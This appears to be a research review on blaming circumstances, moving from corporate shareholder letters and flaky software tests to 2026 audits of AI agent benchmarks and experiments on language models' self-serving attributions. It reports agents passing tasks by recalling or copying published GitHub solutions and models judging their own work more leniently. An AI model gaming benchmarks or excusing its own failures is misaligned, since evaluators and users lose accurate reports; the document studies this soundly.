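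Not all managers blame circumstances. Salancik and Meindl examined letters from 18 companies over 18 years and found that companies with unstable results claimed more responsibility for both good and bad outcomes than stable companies did. When unstable companies did cite the environment, they also announced executive changes. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers lacked real control over results and were trying to appear in control. If so, some of them were taking the blame for results that had external causes, which misleads shareholders as much as a false excuse does.

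### Do firms that blame circumstances do worse later?

A company's results after a bad year might show whether its managers were right to blame circumstances. If a passing problem, such as a mild winter, was really the cause, results should improve when it ends, whereas a problem within the company is likely to keep results poor until someone fixes it.

In Salancik and Meindl's study, unstable companies that blamed the environment later had lower profits than those that accepted blame. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, also found that among 20 electricity and gas utilities between 1978 and 1982, the more a company blamed outside causes for bad results, the worse it tended to do afterwards.

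These samples were small. Lehmberg and Tangpong studied more firms and controlled for factors such as size, debt and profitability before the crisis. Firms that blamed external causes more did not have significantly lower profitability a year later. Their profitability improved less over the two years after the crisis, but the measures of external blame explained only an extra 1.8% of the variation between firms. Accepting blame was not significantly related to either outcome.

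Carrier Management (2015) reported University of Missouri research on the share prices of poorly performing companies. Shares kept falling for a year at companies that blamed others, such as the government or competitors, but stopped falling at those that accepted blame and had a plan to address their problems. The plan may have mattered more than the admission, since investors have good reason to value a company that knows what it will do next.

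A company can recover poorly even if its excuse was true. The external cause may have lasted, as a recession or a new competitor often does. Or the excuse may have done harm, because managers who saw nothing wrong with their strategy didn't adapt it to the new conditions. Western Digital's results declined further in the year after the letter about overproduction, which is consistent with both of these explanations and with a false excuse.

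### Comparing a company with its peers

Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, tried to judge companies' excuses at the time they were made, rather than wait to see what happened. They studied press releases about quarterly earnings from 94 randomly chosen American firms between 1999 and 2005. Investors compare these earnings with analysts' forecasts and call the difference the earnings surprise.

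According to Accounting Today's *Investors Prove Wise at Judging Self-Serving Earnings Explanations*, the sample covered 1,790 quarterly results. In 1,023 of them, the firm either credited itself for meeting or beating the forecast or blamed external causes for missing it. Kimbrough and Wang judged the plausibility of these explanations in two ways:

- **Peer performance.** An external excuse is more plausible if more of the other firms in the industry also report bad news.
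- **Earnings commonality.** An external excuse is more plausible if the firm's earnings usually rise and fall with those of its industry and the wider market.

Suppose a heating-fuel supplier misses its forecast and blames a warm winter. The weather is a plausible cause if most other suppliers also had a bad quarter and this firm's earnings usually move with theirs. If the others did well, the firm has to explain why the same winter hurt only its sales. When a firm credits itself for a good quarter, the claim is more plausible if its peers did badly and its earnings usually move independently of theirs.

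Kimbrough and Wang then measured how each firm's shares moved, relative to the market, in the three days around the announcement. The table shows the average returns for firms with earnings surprises of average size.

| Result and explanation | Least plausible | Most plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the forecast, blamed external causes | −5.11% | −1.42% |
| Beat the forecast, credited the firm | −0.79% | +4.77% |

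Kimbrough and Wang found that investors punished firms much less for bad news when the excuse was plausible. The result held after they controlled for other influences on the market's response, such as firm size and share volatility.

Investors could have been wrong about which excuses to believe, so Kimbrough and Wang also checked whether the same two measures of plausibility were related to how long the earnings surprises, good or bad, lasted. They were, in a way that supported the investors' judgements. This is better evidence than the share prices alone, because it compares the explanations with later earnings. But the results are averages across many firms, and don't establish the cause of any particular bad quarter.

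Less plausible explanations came more often from firms that were larger, had more analysts following them, or were more likely to have insider trading around their announcements. Kimbrough and Wang take this as preliminary evidence that managers make weak excuses when they have more to gain from a high share price.

An excuse can cite a real event and still be wrong. In *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014), from the University of Maryland's Smith School, Kimbrough recalls that many companies blamed the attacks of September 11, 2001 for missed earnings even when the attacks had played no part. The doughnut chain Krispy Kreme attributed its loss of market share to the popularity of low-carbohydrate diets. Those diets were popular, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the loss.

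Comparison with peers can also give the wrong answer, because it shows whether a problem is shared, which is often but not always the same as whether it is external. If a fire destroys the factory of a firm's only supplier, the firm will do badly while its rivals do well, and its explanation will look implausible even though it is true. But if all the banks in a region make the same reckless loans, they will report losses together, and each can plausibly blame the economy.

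### How much external blame fits the firm's circumstances?

Gong, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, tried to separate the part of external blame that a firm's circumstances explain from the part that they don't. They analysed 38,889 annual reports from 5,346 American firms between 1996 and 2019, using the section where the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, requires managers to explain the year's results. Their software counted places where a causal phrase such as "due to" appeared in the same sentence as a word for an external factor, or in the sentence after it.

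Gong and colleagues then predicted how often each firm would cite external factors. They based the prediction on the firm's size, the length of the text, and how closely the firm's revenue usually followed the national economy and the rest of its industry. They called the predicted amount "credible" and the remainder "strategic". Both rose when a firm's profitability fell, so the blame partly reflected firms' real exposure to outside conditions.

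The published coefficients suggest that, for a given fall in profitability, roughly 23% of the increase in external blame was in the credible part and 77% in the strategic part (0.041 and 0.141 out of 0.182). This doesn't mean that 77% of the excuses were false. The strategic part is whatever the prediction left unexplained, and on average the prediction explained only about 10% of the variation in how often firms cited external factors. The rest includes random differences in how people write, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and would also include accurate reports of unusual events, such as a recession that badly hurts a firm whose results rarely follow the economy.

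Gong and colleagues found that share prices reacted more strongly to changes in profitability when firms gave more credible external explanations, whereas Kimbrough and Wang found that plausible excuses softened the reaction to bad news. Gong and colleagues suggest that a credible explanation helps investors see what current results imply for the future. The two studies also measured reactions to different documents, and investors have often already seen the earnings by the time the annual report appears.

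External blame may also protect managers. Gong and colleagues found that chief executives' cash pay depended less on their firm's performance when strategic blame increased. The estimated effect of credible blame was larger (−0.146, compared with −0.079) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study can't show that boards treat the two differently.

Even sincere managers can be wrong about causes. Fahr and Rose (2017), in *Causal Reasoning in Corporate Annual Reports*, studied management reports from Germany's largest companies. The law regulates these reports more closely than shareholder letters, but they showed the self-serving pattern too. When managers blamed external circumstances, the way they process information fitted the evidence better as an explanation than an effort to manage the company's image, which makes deliberate deception less likely as the main cause.

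### Is the fault nearly always in your own code?

Programmers have a traditional rule that they should suspect their own code first. In *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), Andrew Hunt and David Thomas phrase it as "'select' isn't broken". They describe a senior engineer who was convinced that `select`, a standard operating system function, was faulty. The engineer spent weeks writing workarounds, then read the documentation and fixed the problem in minutes. Every other networking program on the machine worked properly, so a comparison with those programs would have pointed to the engineer's own code.

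Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* cites two studies, from 1973 and 1984, in which programmers had caused roughly 95% of reported errors. Systems software, such as the operating system, caused about 2%, other software another 2%, and hardware 1%. The studies are old, but a widely used operating system has still had far more testing than newly written code.

Software users often blame the software by filing bug reports, but many of these reports do not describe bugs. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) manually checked more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects. About a third of those classified as bugs were something else, such as requests for new features or changes to the documentation. This figure does not measure how often users wrongly blame the software, because someone who reports a missing feature as a bug may still be right that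 the software, and not their own mistake, prevented them from doing what they wanted.

Developers also close bug reports because they can't reproduce the problem. *Works for Me!* (Erfani Joorabchi et al., 2014) found that these made up 17% of all reports on average. It examined 120 that developers had later marked as fixed. In 66% of these, someone had reproduced the problem and repaired it, so the original reporter had been right. Developers who reject a report are also judging their own work, so they have the same motive as users to blame the other side.

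### When the test is at fault

The answer is very different for automated tests. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. If a test fails after a programmer changes the code, then passes on a rerun, the change may not have caused the failure.

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (John Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. Yet about 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

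Flakiness can cause most test failures even when it is rare, as long as mistakes in the code are rarer. Suppose 10,000 runs of previously passing tests produce 150 failures from flakiness and 30 from mistakes in new code. Flakiness causes only 1.5% of the runs to fail, but those are 83% of the failures (150 ÷ 180). Someone who always blamed the test would usually be right but would miss all 30 mistakes.

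Google's 84% is compatible with the older figure of 95% because the two describe different failures. The older studies classified software errors by origin. Google counted changes in test results, and one unreliable test can produce many such changes without any new error in the software. Programmers also usually test their code before submitting it to a shared system, which removes many of their own mistakes but leaves the unreliable tests in place. So a programmer could be right to suspect the code when a new function first fails its test, and also right to suspect the test if it fails an hour later after an unrelated change.

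When a test fails and then passes on a second attempt, the first failure may still have exposed a bug in the program. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 201 code changes in open-source projects that dealt with flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. The most common cause was a test that didn't wait properly for another operation to finish. But about a quarter of the repairs changed the program being tested, and nearly all of those fixed a bug in it. For example, two parts of a program may corrupt a record if they happen to update it at the same time. The test will then fail only occasionally, and a programmer who reruns it until it passes will blame the test and leave in a bug that users could encounter.

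## When an AI agent fails, how often is the task or its tools at fault?

Researchers measure AI agents mainly with benchmarks that grade their work with hidden tests, so agents often can't read a test they suspect is wrong, the way programmers usually can. If a hidden test rejects correct work, the benchmark records a failure that the agent didn't cause. During 2026, several groups reviewed benchmark tasks and failed runs to find out how often this happens.

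### How a benchmark decides that an agent has failed

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that were reported on GitHub in 12 open-source Python projects and that developers later fixed. The agent receives the text of the report and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to solve the problem. Two sets of tests then grade its changes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the changes, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

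The result depends on the instructions, the working environment and the tests as well as the agent, and any of them can be faulty.

One SWE-bench task shows how a test can be too strict. The task is to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers have written into their Python code. The original solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the instructions never mention it. An agent that produces the right diagrams using a function with another name will fail with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

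In another task, the original developer fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once, so the tests check all three fixes, but the agent's instructions describe only one of the problems. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem, then failed the tests for the other two. It first classified such cases as faults in the tests and later renamed the category "underspecified prompts". Either name is reasonable, since describing all three problems or testing only the described one would repair the task.

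The environment can also contradict the instructions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task in which the agent is told to inspect a project's history with the program `git`, but the machine has neither `git` nor the history.

A benchmark's reference solution or grading script may not match the task's instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks that an agent will fail if it does exactly what it was told. One tells the agent to analyse one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. The other asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searches the list for ordinary drug names.

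Both faults had survived several rounds of expert review. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who build a task know their own solution too well to notice which details they left out of the instructions. In SWE-bench, the original developers also wrote most of the tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

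In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second review, which covered only the 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

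OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, as with `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the instructions hadn't described, and the other 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tasks are more likely to cause trouble, so the 59.4% can't be applied to all of SWE-bench Verified. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks that nobody reviewed this time may have faults too. The 59.4% also isn't the share of o3's failures that the tasks caused, because a model can write bad code for a task that also has a bad test.

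OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later audited the benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 that might be broken. Those 286 then went through two parallel reviews.

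In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and explore the project's code, which helped them distinguish gaps that a developer could fill by reading nearby code from gaps that nobody could fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five software engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

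The two reviews agreed fairly well that the tasks were faulty. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict for any of the 286 tasks. The reviews agreed less about what was wrong, with the engineers' judgements matching the agent review's categories in 74% of cases. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little and so accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

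Both reviews covered only tasks the filter had selected, so they would have missed any faults in the other tasks. But reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may be more likely to call them broken.

### Where does the agent's error end and the task's fault begin?

Reviewers need a rule for deciding whether the task or the agent is at fault, because nearly all instructions leave something out. Wang and colleagues wrote one for an AI auditor that inspects benchmark tasks. The rule is to imagine giving the instructions to five competent developers who haven't seen the tests. If most of them would write code that fails the tests, the task is at fault.

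Under this rule, the agent is at fault if it misreads a clear requirement, makes a coding mistake, doesn't know a standard technique or runs out of time because it chose an inefficient method. The wasteful loop that caused a timeout in the earlier example would therefore be the agent's fault. The task is at fault if the necessary information isn't in the instructions, the files provided or ordinary professional knowledge. It is also at fault if two competent developers could read the instructions differently and the tests accept only one reading.

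When a solution is unfinished, the auditor must check whether the instructions required the missing part or only the tests did. Under the rule, a very hard task does not count as faulty if it is clearly described, no matter how many agents fail it.

The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of them, meaning faults that make a task nearly impossible to understand or grade fairly. Another 15.1% had only minor faults, which a competent developer could overcome with some work. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and most common in tests of AI safety (42.2%), where grading often depends on another model's judgement.

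The auditor makes mistakes too. When human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partial matches count. Wang and colleagues also compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently repaired. The auditor had found 14 of them.

Tu and colleagues tested five models as auditors on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already reviewed. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 faults the experts had corrected, though the best single model found only 13. All five also found a fault the experts had missed, a reference solution that discards two samples the instructions don't mention. In ScienceAgentBench, the source of the heart-recording and drug-list tasks, the method found 12 faults that the benchmark's makers confirmed.

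*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) treats a task's tests as over-strict unless every reasonable correct solution would pass. This standard faults the tests more readily than one that requires only most such solutions to pass. The paper flagged a task only if two models both judged its tests over-strict. On tasks where earlier evidence had already settled whether the tests were fair, this method caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

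The many audits of SWE-bench Pro show how much the answer depends on the rule for counting a task as faulty. An independent audit posted on the LessWrong forum, *swe bench pro is even worse*, classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. In the most extensive audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%).

| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it counted | Share of 731 tasks |
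|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Major faults found by an AI auditor | 12% |
| *swe bench pro is even worse* | Tasks judged unsolvable | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agent review | Broken tasks | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Over-strict tests, mild or severe | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

The 66% includes many small repairs. For 223 of the tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests when it needed to run only a few. They also had engineers check the 200 tasks that their AI audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the complaint in 45 of them. The 66% is an unusually broad count. The other estimates run from about 12% to 35%, and most of them concern faults that could make correct work fail.

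### What share of failed runs does this explain?

To estimate how often an agent's failures have external causes, researchers have to start from the failures. The share of tasks that are faulty is a different figure, because an agent can fail a sound task or pass a faulty one.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined runs that had scored zero by agents that browse websites and operate desktop software. They randomly selected 150 published runs from five benchmarks, spread across different agents. Two language models read the complete record of each run, including screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

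The recorded failure was wrong in 15.3% of the runs. In 16 runs the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result, and in 7 the task was impossible. Another 5 runs were unclear, and the remaining 122 were real failures by the agent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

How often the task or its tools were at fault varied by benchmark, though the samples are too small for precise comparisons. WebArena's grader rejected acceptable answers in 5 of 23 runs. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents met obstacles such as dead search engines and bot-blocking tests in 5 of 23 runs. One OSWorld task required an agent to report the battery percentage of a machine that had no battery information. The auditors found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, where one agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen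 didn't change.

Auditors who see less evidence tend to miss external faults. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one of the two models found 8 correct but rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Two groups of people also disagreed on the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, with one group judging 20.2% of the failures wrongly recorded and the other 13.5%.

This 15.3% is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, largely because OpenAI counted tasks, and only ones that a strong model had struggled with, while Dong and colleagues counted failed runs, including many with ordinary causes.

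*ProbeAgent* (2026) attributed an even smaller share of failures to the harness, 3.1% of 940, and classified 95.0% as substantive. But a manual check of 20 of its task environments found that 6 had a wrong expected answer or were ambiguous about the required format. Task faults can therefore be common even when few failures are attributed to the harness.

Researchers may also discard external failures before they start counting. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, excludes the roughly 27% of runs that ended in problems such as crashed machines, failed logins and interruptions by the model provider. It keeps runs that timed out but grades whatever the agent had finished by then, and 11.8% of those runs passed. Counting only the remaining failures would greatly underestimate how often something outside the agent stopped its work.

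The most direct evidence for coding agents comes from regrading their rejected work. Aggarwal and Hu examined the 30 best published sets of results for SWE-bench Verified. On average, these agents solved 31% of the tasks with over-strict tests and 88% of the others. After a model rewrote the over-strict tests to accept a wider range of solutions, 61% of 2,186 rejected solutions passed.

Of the 500 tasks, 117 were flagged. The average agent failed about 127 tasks, including 81 of the flagged ones. About 44 of its rejected solutions passed the rewritten tests, which suggests that faulty tests caused roughly 35% of its failures. The true share may be lower, because a looser test can also accept wrong work. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected solutions passed the loosened versions.

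### Why external blame becomes more credible as agents improve

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are broken, and every agent fails those 100. An agent that solves half of the 900 sound tasks fails the other 450, so broken tasks account for 100 of its 550 failures, or 18%. A better agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only 45 of them, so broken tasks account for 100 of its 145 failures, or 69%.

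| Sound tasks solved | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on broken tasks | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

In general, if *b* is the share of tasks that are broken and *s* is the share of sound tasks that the agent solves:

share of failures due to broken tasks = *b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

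If both agents blamed the task for every failure, the weaker one would usually be wrong and the stronger one usually right. The stronger agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, so faulty tasks cause a larger share of its failures. Flaky tests came to account for most new test failures at Google for the same reason, because real breakages were rarer.

The results from SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. Harder tasks tended to have more over-strict tests, but even among tasks of similar difficulty, the agents' success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on the flagged ones.

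As agents improve, blaming the environment becomes more credible only if the tasks stay the same. If the agent that solved 95% of the sound tasks moves to a harder benchmark and solves half of its sound tasks, the share of failures due to broken tasks falls back to 18%, assuming one task in ten is broken there as well. Repairing the tasks also lowers the share, but a very strong agent may have so few failures left that a few remaining faults could still explain a large share of them. The best agent solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, which leaves four failures. If faulty tasks caused two of those failures, external causes would explain half of them.

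### Agents can pass broken tasks

Agents sometimes pass broken tasks, although the example assumes they always fail them. OpenAI reported that the best result on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 others, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. With the agent review's lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

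Some of these tasks are broken in the agent's favour because their tests accept incomplete work. In others, the agent may happen to choose the name or format that the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that people had rated as fair but both of their judges flagged, for reasons such as tests requiring an exact error message that the instructions didn't specify. Nearly all the top agents passed these four tasks, probably because the agents tend to make the same choices as the original developers.

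Models may also have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to complete from the instructions. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote from memory that the setting had probably appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. Other agents can look the answer up. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied the published solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

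Ambiguous instructions don't make an agent fail a task if the tests don't check the ambiguous point. *TestJack* (2026) found at least one unclear requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. It examined two of these in detail, and every run it audited had passed the official tests.

These passes reduce the share of failures that come from broken tasks. If the agent that solves 95% of sound tasks also passes 31 of the 100 broken ones, the broken tasks account for 69 of its 114 failures, or 61% instead of 69%. Some of those 69 failures may also be the agent's own fault. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, 39% of the rejected solutions still failed after the model had loosened the tests. So an agent that correctly reports an unfair test may still be wrong to blame its failure on that test.

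### Tools that report success without acting

A faulty tool may not cause any failure. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records, and some tasks require the agent to add information, such as a test order, to a record. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that the tool returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark changes the record.

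The simplification was deliberate, and the benchmark's paper describes it, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader also treats the success message as evidence that the agent made the change. Since no record actually changes, the scores can show only whether the agent wrote a suitable request.

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. They already knew of some of these defects when they chose the tools, so the figures don't show how common defects are. However, they checked all 25 tools that change something in AgentDojo, a benchmark for the security of agents, and at least five didn't work as described. One is described as removing a cancelled event from the calendar, but it only marks the event as cancelled, so the event still appears when the agent lists that day's appointments.

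In tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled that check, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 action sequences that do. The grader passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them with the repaired one, so it was rewarding agents for charges that the tool should have refused.

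Audits like these don't measure whether agents notice such faults while they work. An agent can detect the calendar tool's fault by listing the day's appointments again, because the event it tried to cancel will still be there. If it instead trusts the tool's reply, it will tell the user the event is gone.

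## Do language models blame circumstances in controlled experiments?

The benchmark audits measure how often something other than the agent caused a failure, but not what agents say caused it. To study that, researchers have adapted psychologists' experiments to language models. Some researchers tell a model that it succeeded or failed and compare its explanations for the two outcomes. Others keep the failure the same but vary whether the model explains it as the one who failed or as an onlooker.

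### Telling a model that it succeeded or failed

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran an early large test, looking for 30 human biases in 20 language models. For the self-serving bias, they wrote 1,000 pairs of questions about work in companies. One question in each pair told the model it had failed at a task, and the other told it that it had succeeded. The model then rated, from 1 to 7, how far internal factors explained its performance. It answered the two questions separately, so it couldn't compare them. Each pair of answers received a score:

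score = (internal rating after success − internal rating after failure) ÷ the larger of the two ratings

A model that rates internal factors at 5 after success and 4 after failure scores 0.2. If it gives the same rating both times, it scores 0.

The average was about 0.2, so the models typically gave internal factors somewhat more weight after success than after failure, as people do. But the scores varied widely. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 0.59, and Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, scored 0.79. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Llama model showed almost no bias, with scores of 0.02 and 0.03. Model size didn't predict the score either, since the smaller version of GPT-4o scored only 0.08. Newer models have replaced all 20, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

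As in many experiments on people, a low internal rating after failure doesn't show that the model blamed anything else. The models also hadn't done the tasks, so they had no evidence about why they had supposedly failed.

The gap may have little to do with whose results the model is explaining. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain other people's results, such as a student failing a programming class, by effort, ability, task difficulty or luck. The models still tended to explain success by effort or ability and failure by difficulty or luck. Overall, the smallest of the three main models favoured external causes, while the two larger ones favoured internal causes. Malberg and colleagues didn't ask their models to explain the same successes and failures presented as somebody else's, so their test can't separate a bias about oneself from a general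 habit of explaining success and failure differently.

Malberg and colleagues did vary the model's role in another test. They described a controversial action, cast the model as either the one who took it or an observer, and asked it to choose between an explanation based on character and one based on the situation. The score was highest when the model cited the situation for its own action and character for someone else's. The average score was only 0.10, and no model scored above 0.23. However, the test covered controversial actions rather than failure at a task.

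### Failures with no clear cause

In the experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues applied this change of role to failures. Their 200 ambiguous records, called the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, cover ten kinds of work, including coding, customer service, translation and mathematics. In half of the records, a person gives an agent a request, and in the other half, one agent plans the work and another carries it out.

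In one coding record, an agent is asked to clean up a file that has "a lot of dead imports and unused functions". It deletes 12 lines and reports that it has finished, but doesn't update any tests. The cause is partly external, because the request didn't define "clean up", and partly internal, because the agent could have asked what the requester wanted or taken a standard precaution.

The table combines each model's two answers to a record, one given as the agent that had done the work (the actor) and one as an outside reviewer. An external cause usually meant a fault in the request or instructions. Each half of the benchmark has 100 records, so each figure is both a count and a percentage.

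| Model | Both roles blame the agent | Only the actor blames circumstances | Only the reviewer blames circumstances | Both roles blame circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests from a person** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 74 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51 | 29 | 4 | 16 |
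| **Instructions from another agent** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 23 | 3 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 23 | 10 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 23 | 5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 31 | 8 | 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 28 | 25 | 4 | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 29 | 3 | 36 |

The actor blamed circumstances while the reviewer blamed the agent in 5% to 29% of cases with a human request and 23% to 31% of cases between agents. This resembles the pattern that Malle's meta-analysis found in people's explanations of bad events.

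A model may give different answers to the same close question, so some of these disagreements would occur even if role had no effect. Such inconsistency should produce about equally many switches in each direction, so the fourth column gives a rough idea of its size. For GPT-5 in the cases between agents, 23 switches went in the expected direction and 10 in the opposite one, a difference of 13 percentage points. For the other models, the difference in those cases was 18 to 26 points. Role therefore had a real effect in the cases between agents. In GPT-5.1's cases with a human request, the split was 5 to 1, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

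In the failures with human requests, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints 94% of the time, so its role could change the answer in only a few cases. This is a simpler explanation for its 5% than Li and colleagues' interpretation that more capable models are less affected by their role, though not immune. The cases between agents also don't support their interpretation, because GPT-5.1 had the same 23% there as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

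Those failures may not have been very ambiguous. Li and colleagues created them by telling GPT-5.1 to write a request that left out something "that seems obvious to a human". The agent in the record then had to follow the literal request and miss what the person needed. Many people would say that a competent assistant should meet an obvious need, so blaming the agent is reasonable. GPT-5.1 was also judging records it had written itself. Li and colleagues say the models generally sided with the user, but without an independent verdict on each record, nobody can tell whether the models were too hard on the agent.

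The gap between the roles is similarly hard to interpret, because the actor may be too lenient, the reviewer too harsh, or both. Li and colleagues did not include a third condition in which a model judged the record without either role, so their experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Do the prompts invite defensiveness?

In the benchmark's published example, the actor is told only that the history "was performed by YOU", and the reviewer is told that another agent performed it. Both then receive the same request to analyse the primary cause of the outcome. Neither is instructed to play someone who blames circumstances, an instruction that could itself lead a model to do so.

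The prompts for the cases with human requests are less clear. GPT-5.1 wrote two prompts for each record, and its instructions described one as being for a helpful assistant and the other for a quality-assurance reviewer. Neither description includes a request for excuses, but a reviewer's job is to find faults, so some of the gap could come from the reviewer looking for the agent's mistakes.

Li and colleagues did ask for defensiveness in their later work on failures with known causes. One of their prompts for generating training examples tells the model to play a "Frustrated Executor" who feels "set up to fail". The answers show that a model can imitate a defensive worker, but not that it would be defensive without being asked. The results in the table don't have this problem.

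Another difficulty is that the actor had not done the work itself. It read a record that GPT-5.1 had written and accepted the work as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) suggests that this may matter a good deal. It compared how ten leading models rated actions such as code changes and steps on a computer. The models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or by people. These were ratings of quality, not judgements about causes, but if blame follows the same pattern, the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark would underestimate the bias in agents that explain their own work.

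Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the six models, to start with the explanation its role suggested, argue the opposite case and then decide from the evidence. After this training, only the actor blamed circumstances in 11% of the cases between agents, down from 29%. The training used financial questions, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of problem. The model's answers became more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

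### Sharing credit and blame with a partner

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) has models make their own choices in a task that 764 people had already done. In each round, players choose one of nine numbered locations to look for food. Higher-numbered locations offer larger rewards but a greater chance of a predator attack, in which the player loses points. After practising alone for 120 rounds, players are paired for another 60. The two choose separately, and both go to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, so if one chooses 3 and the other 6, they go to 5.

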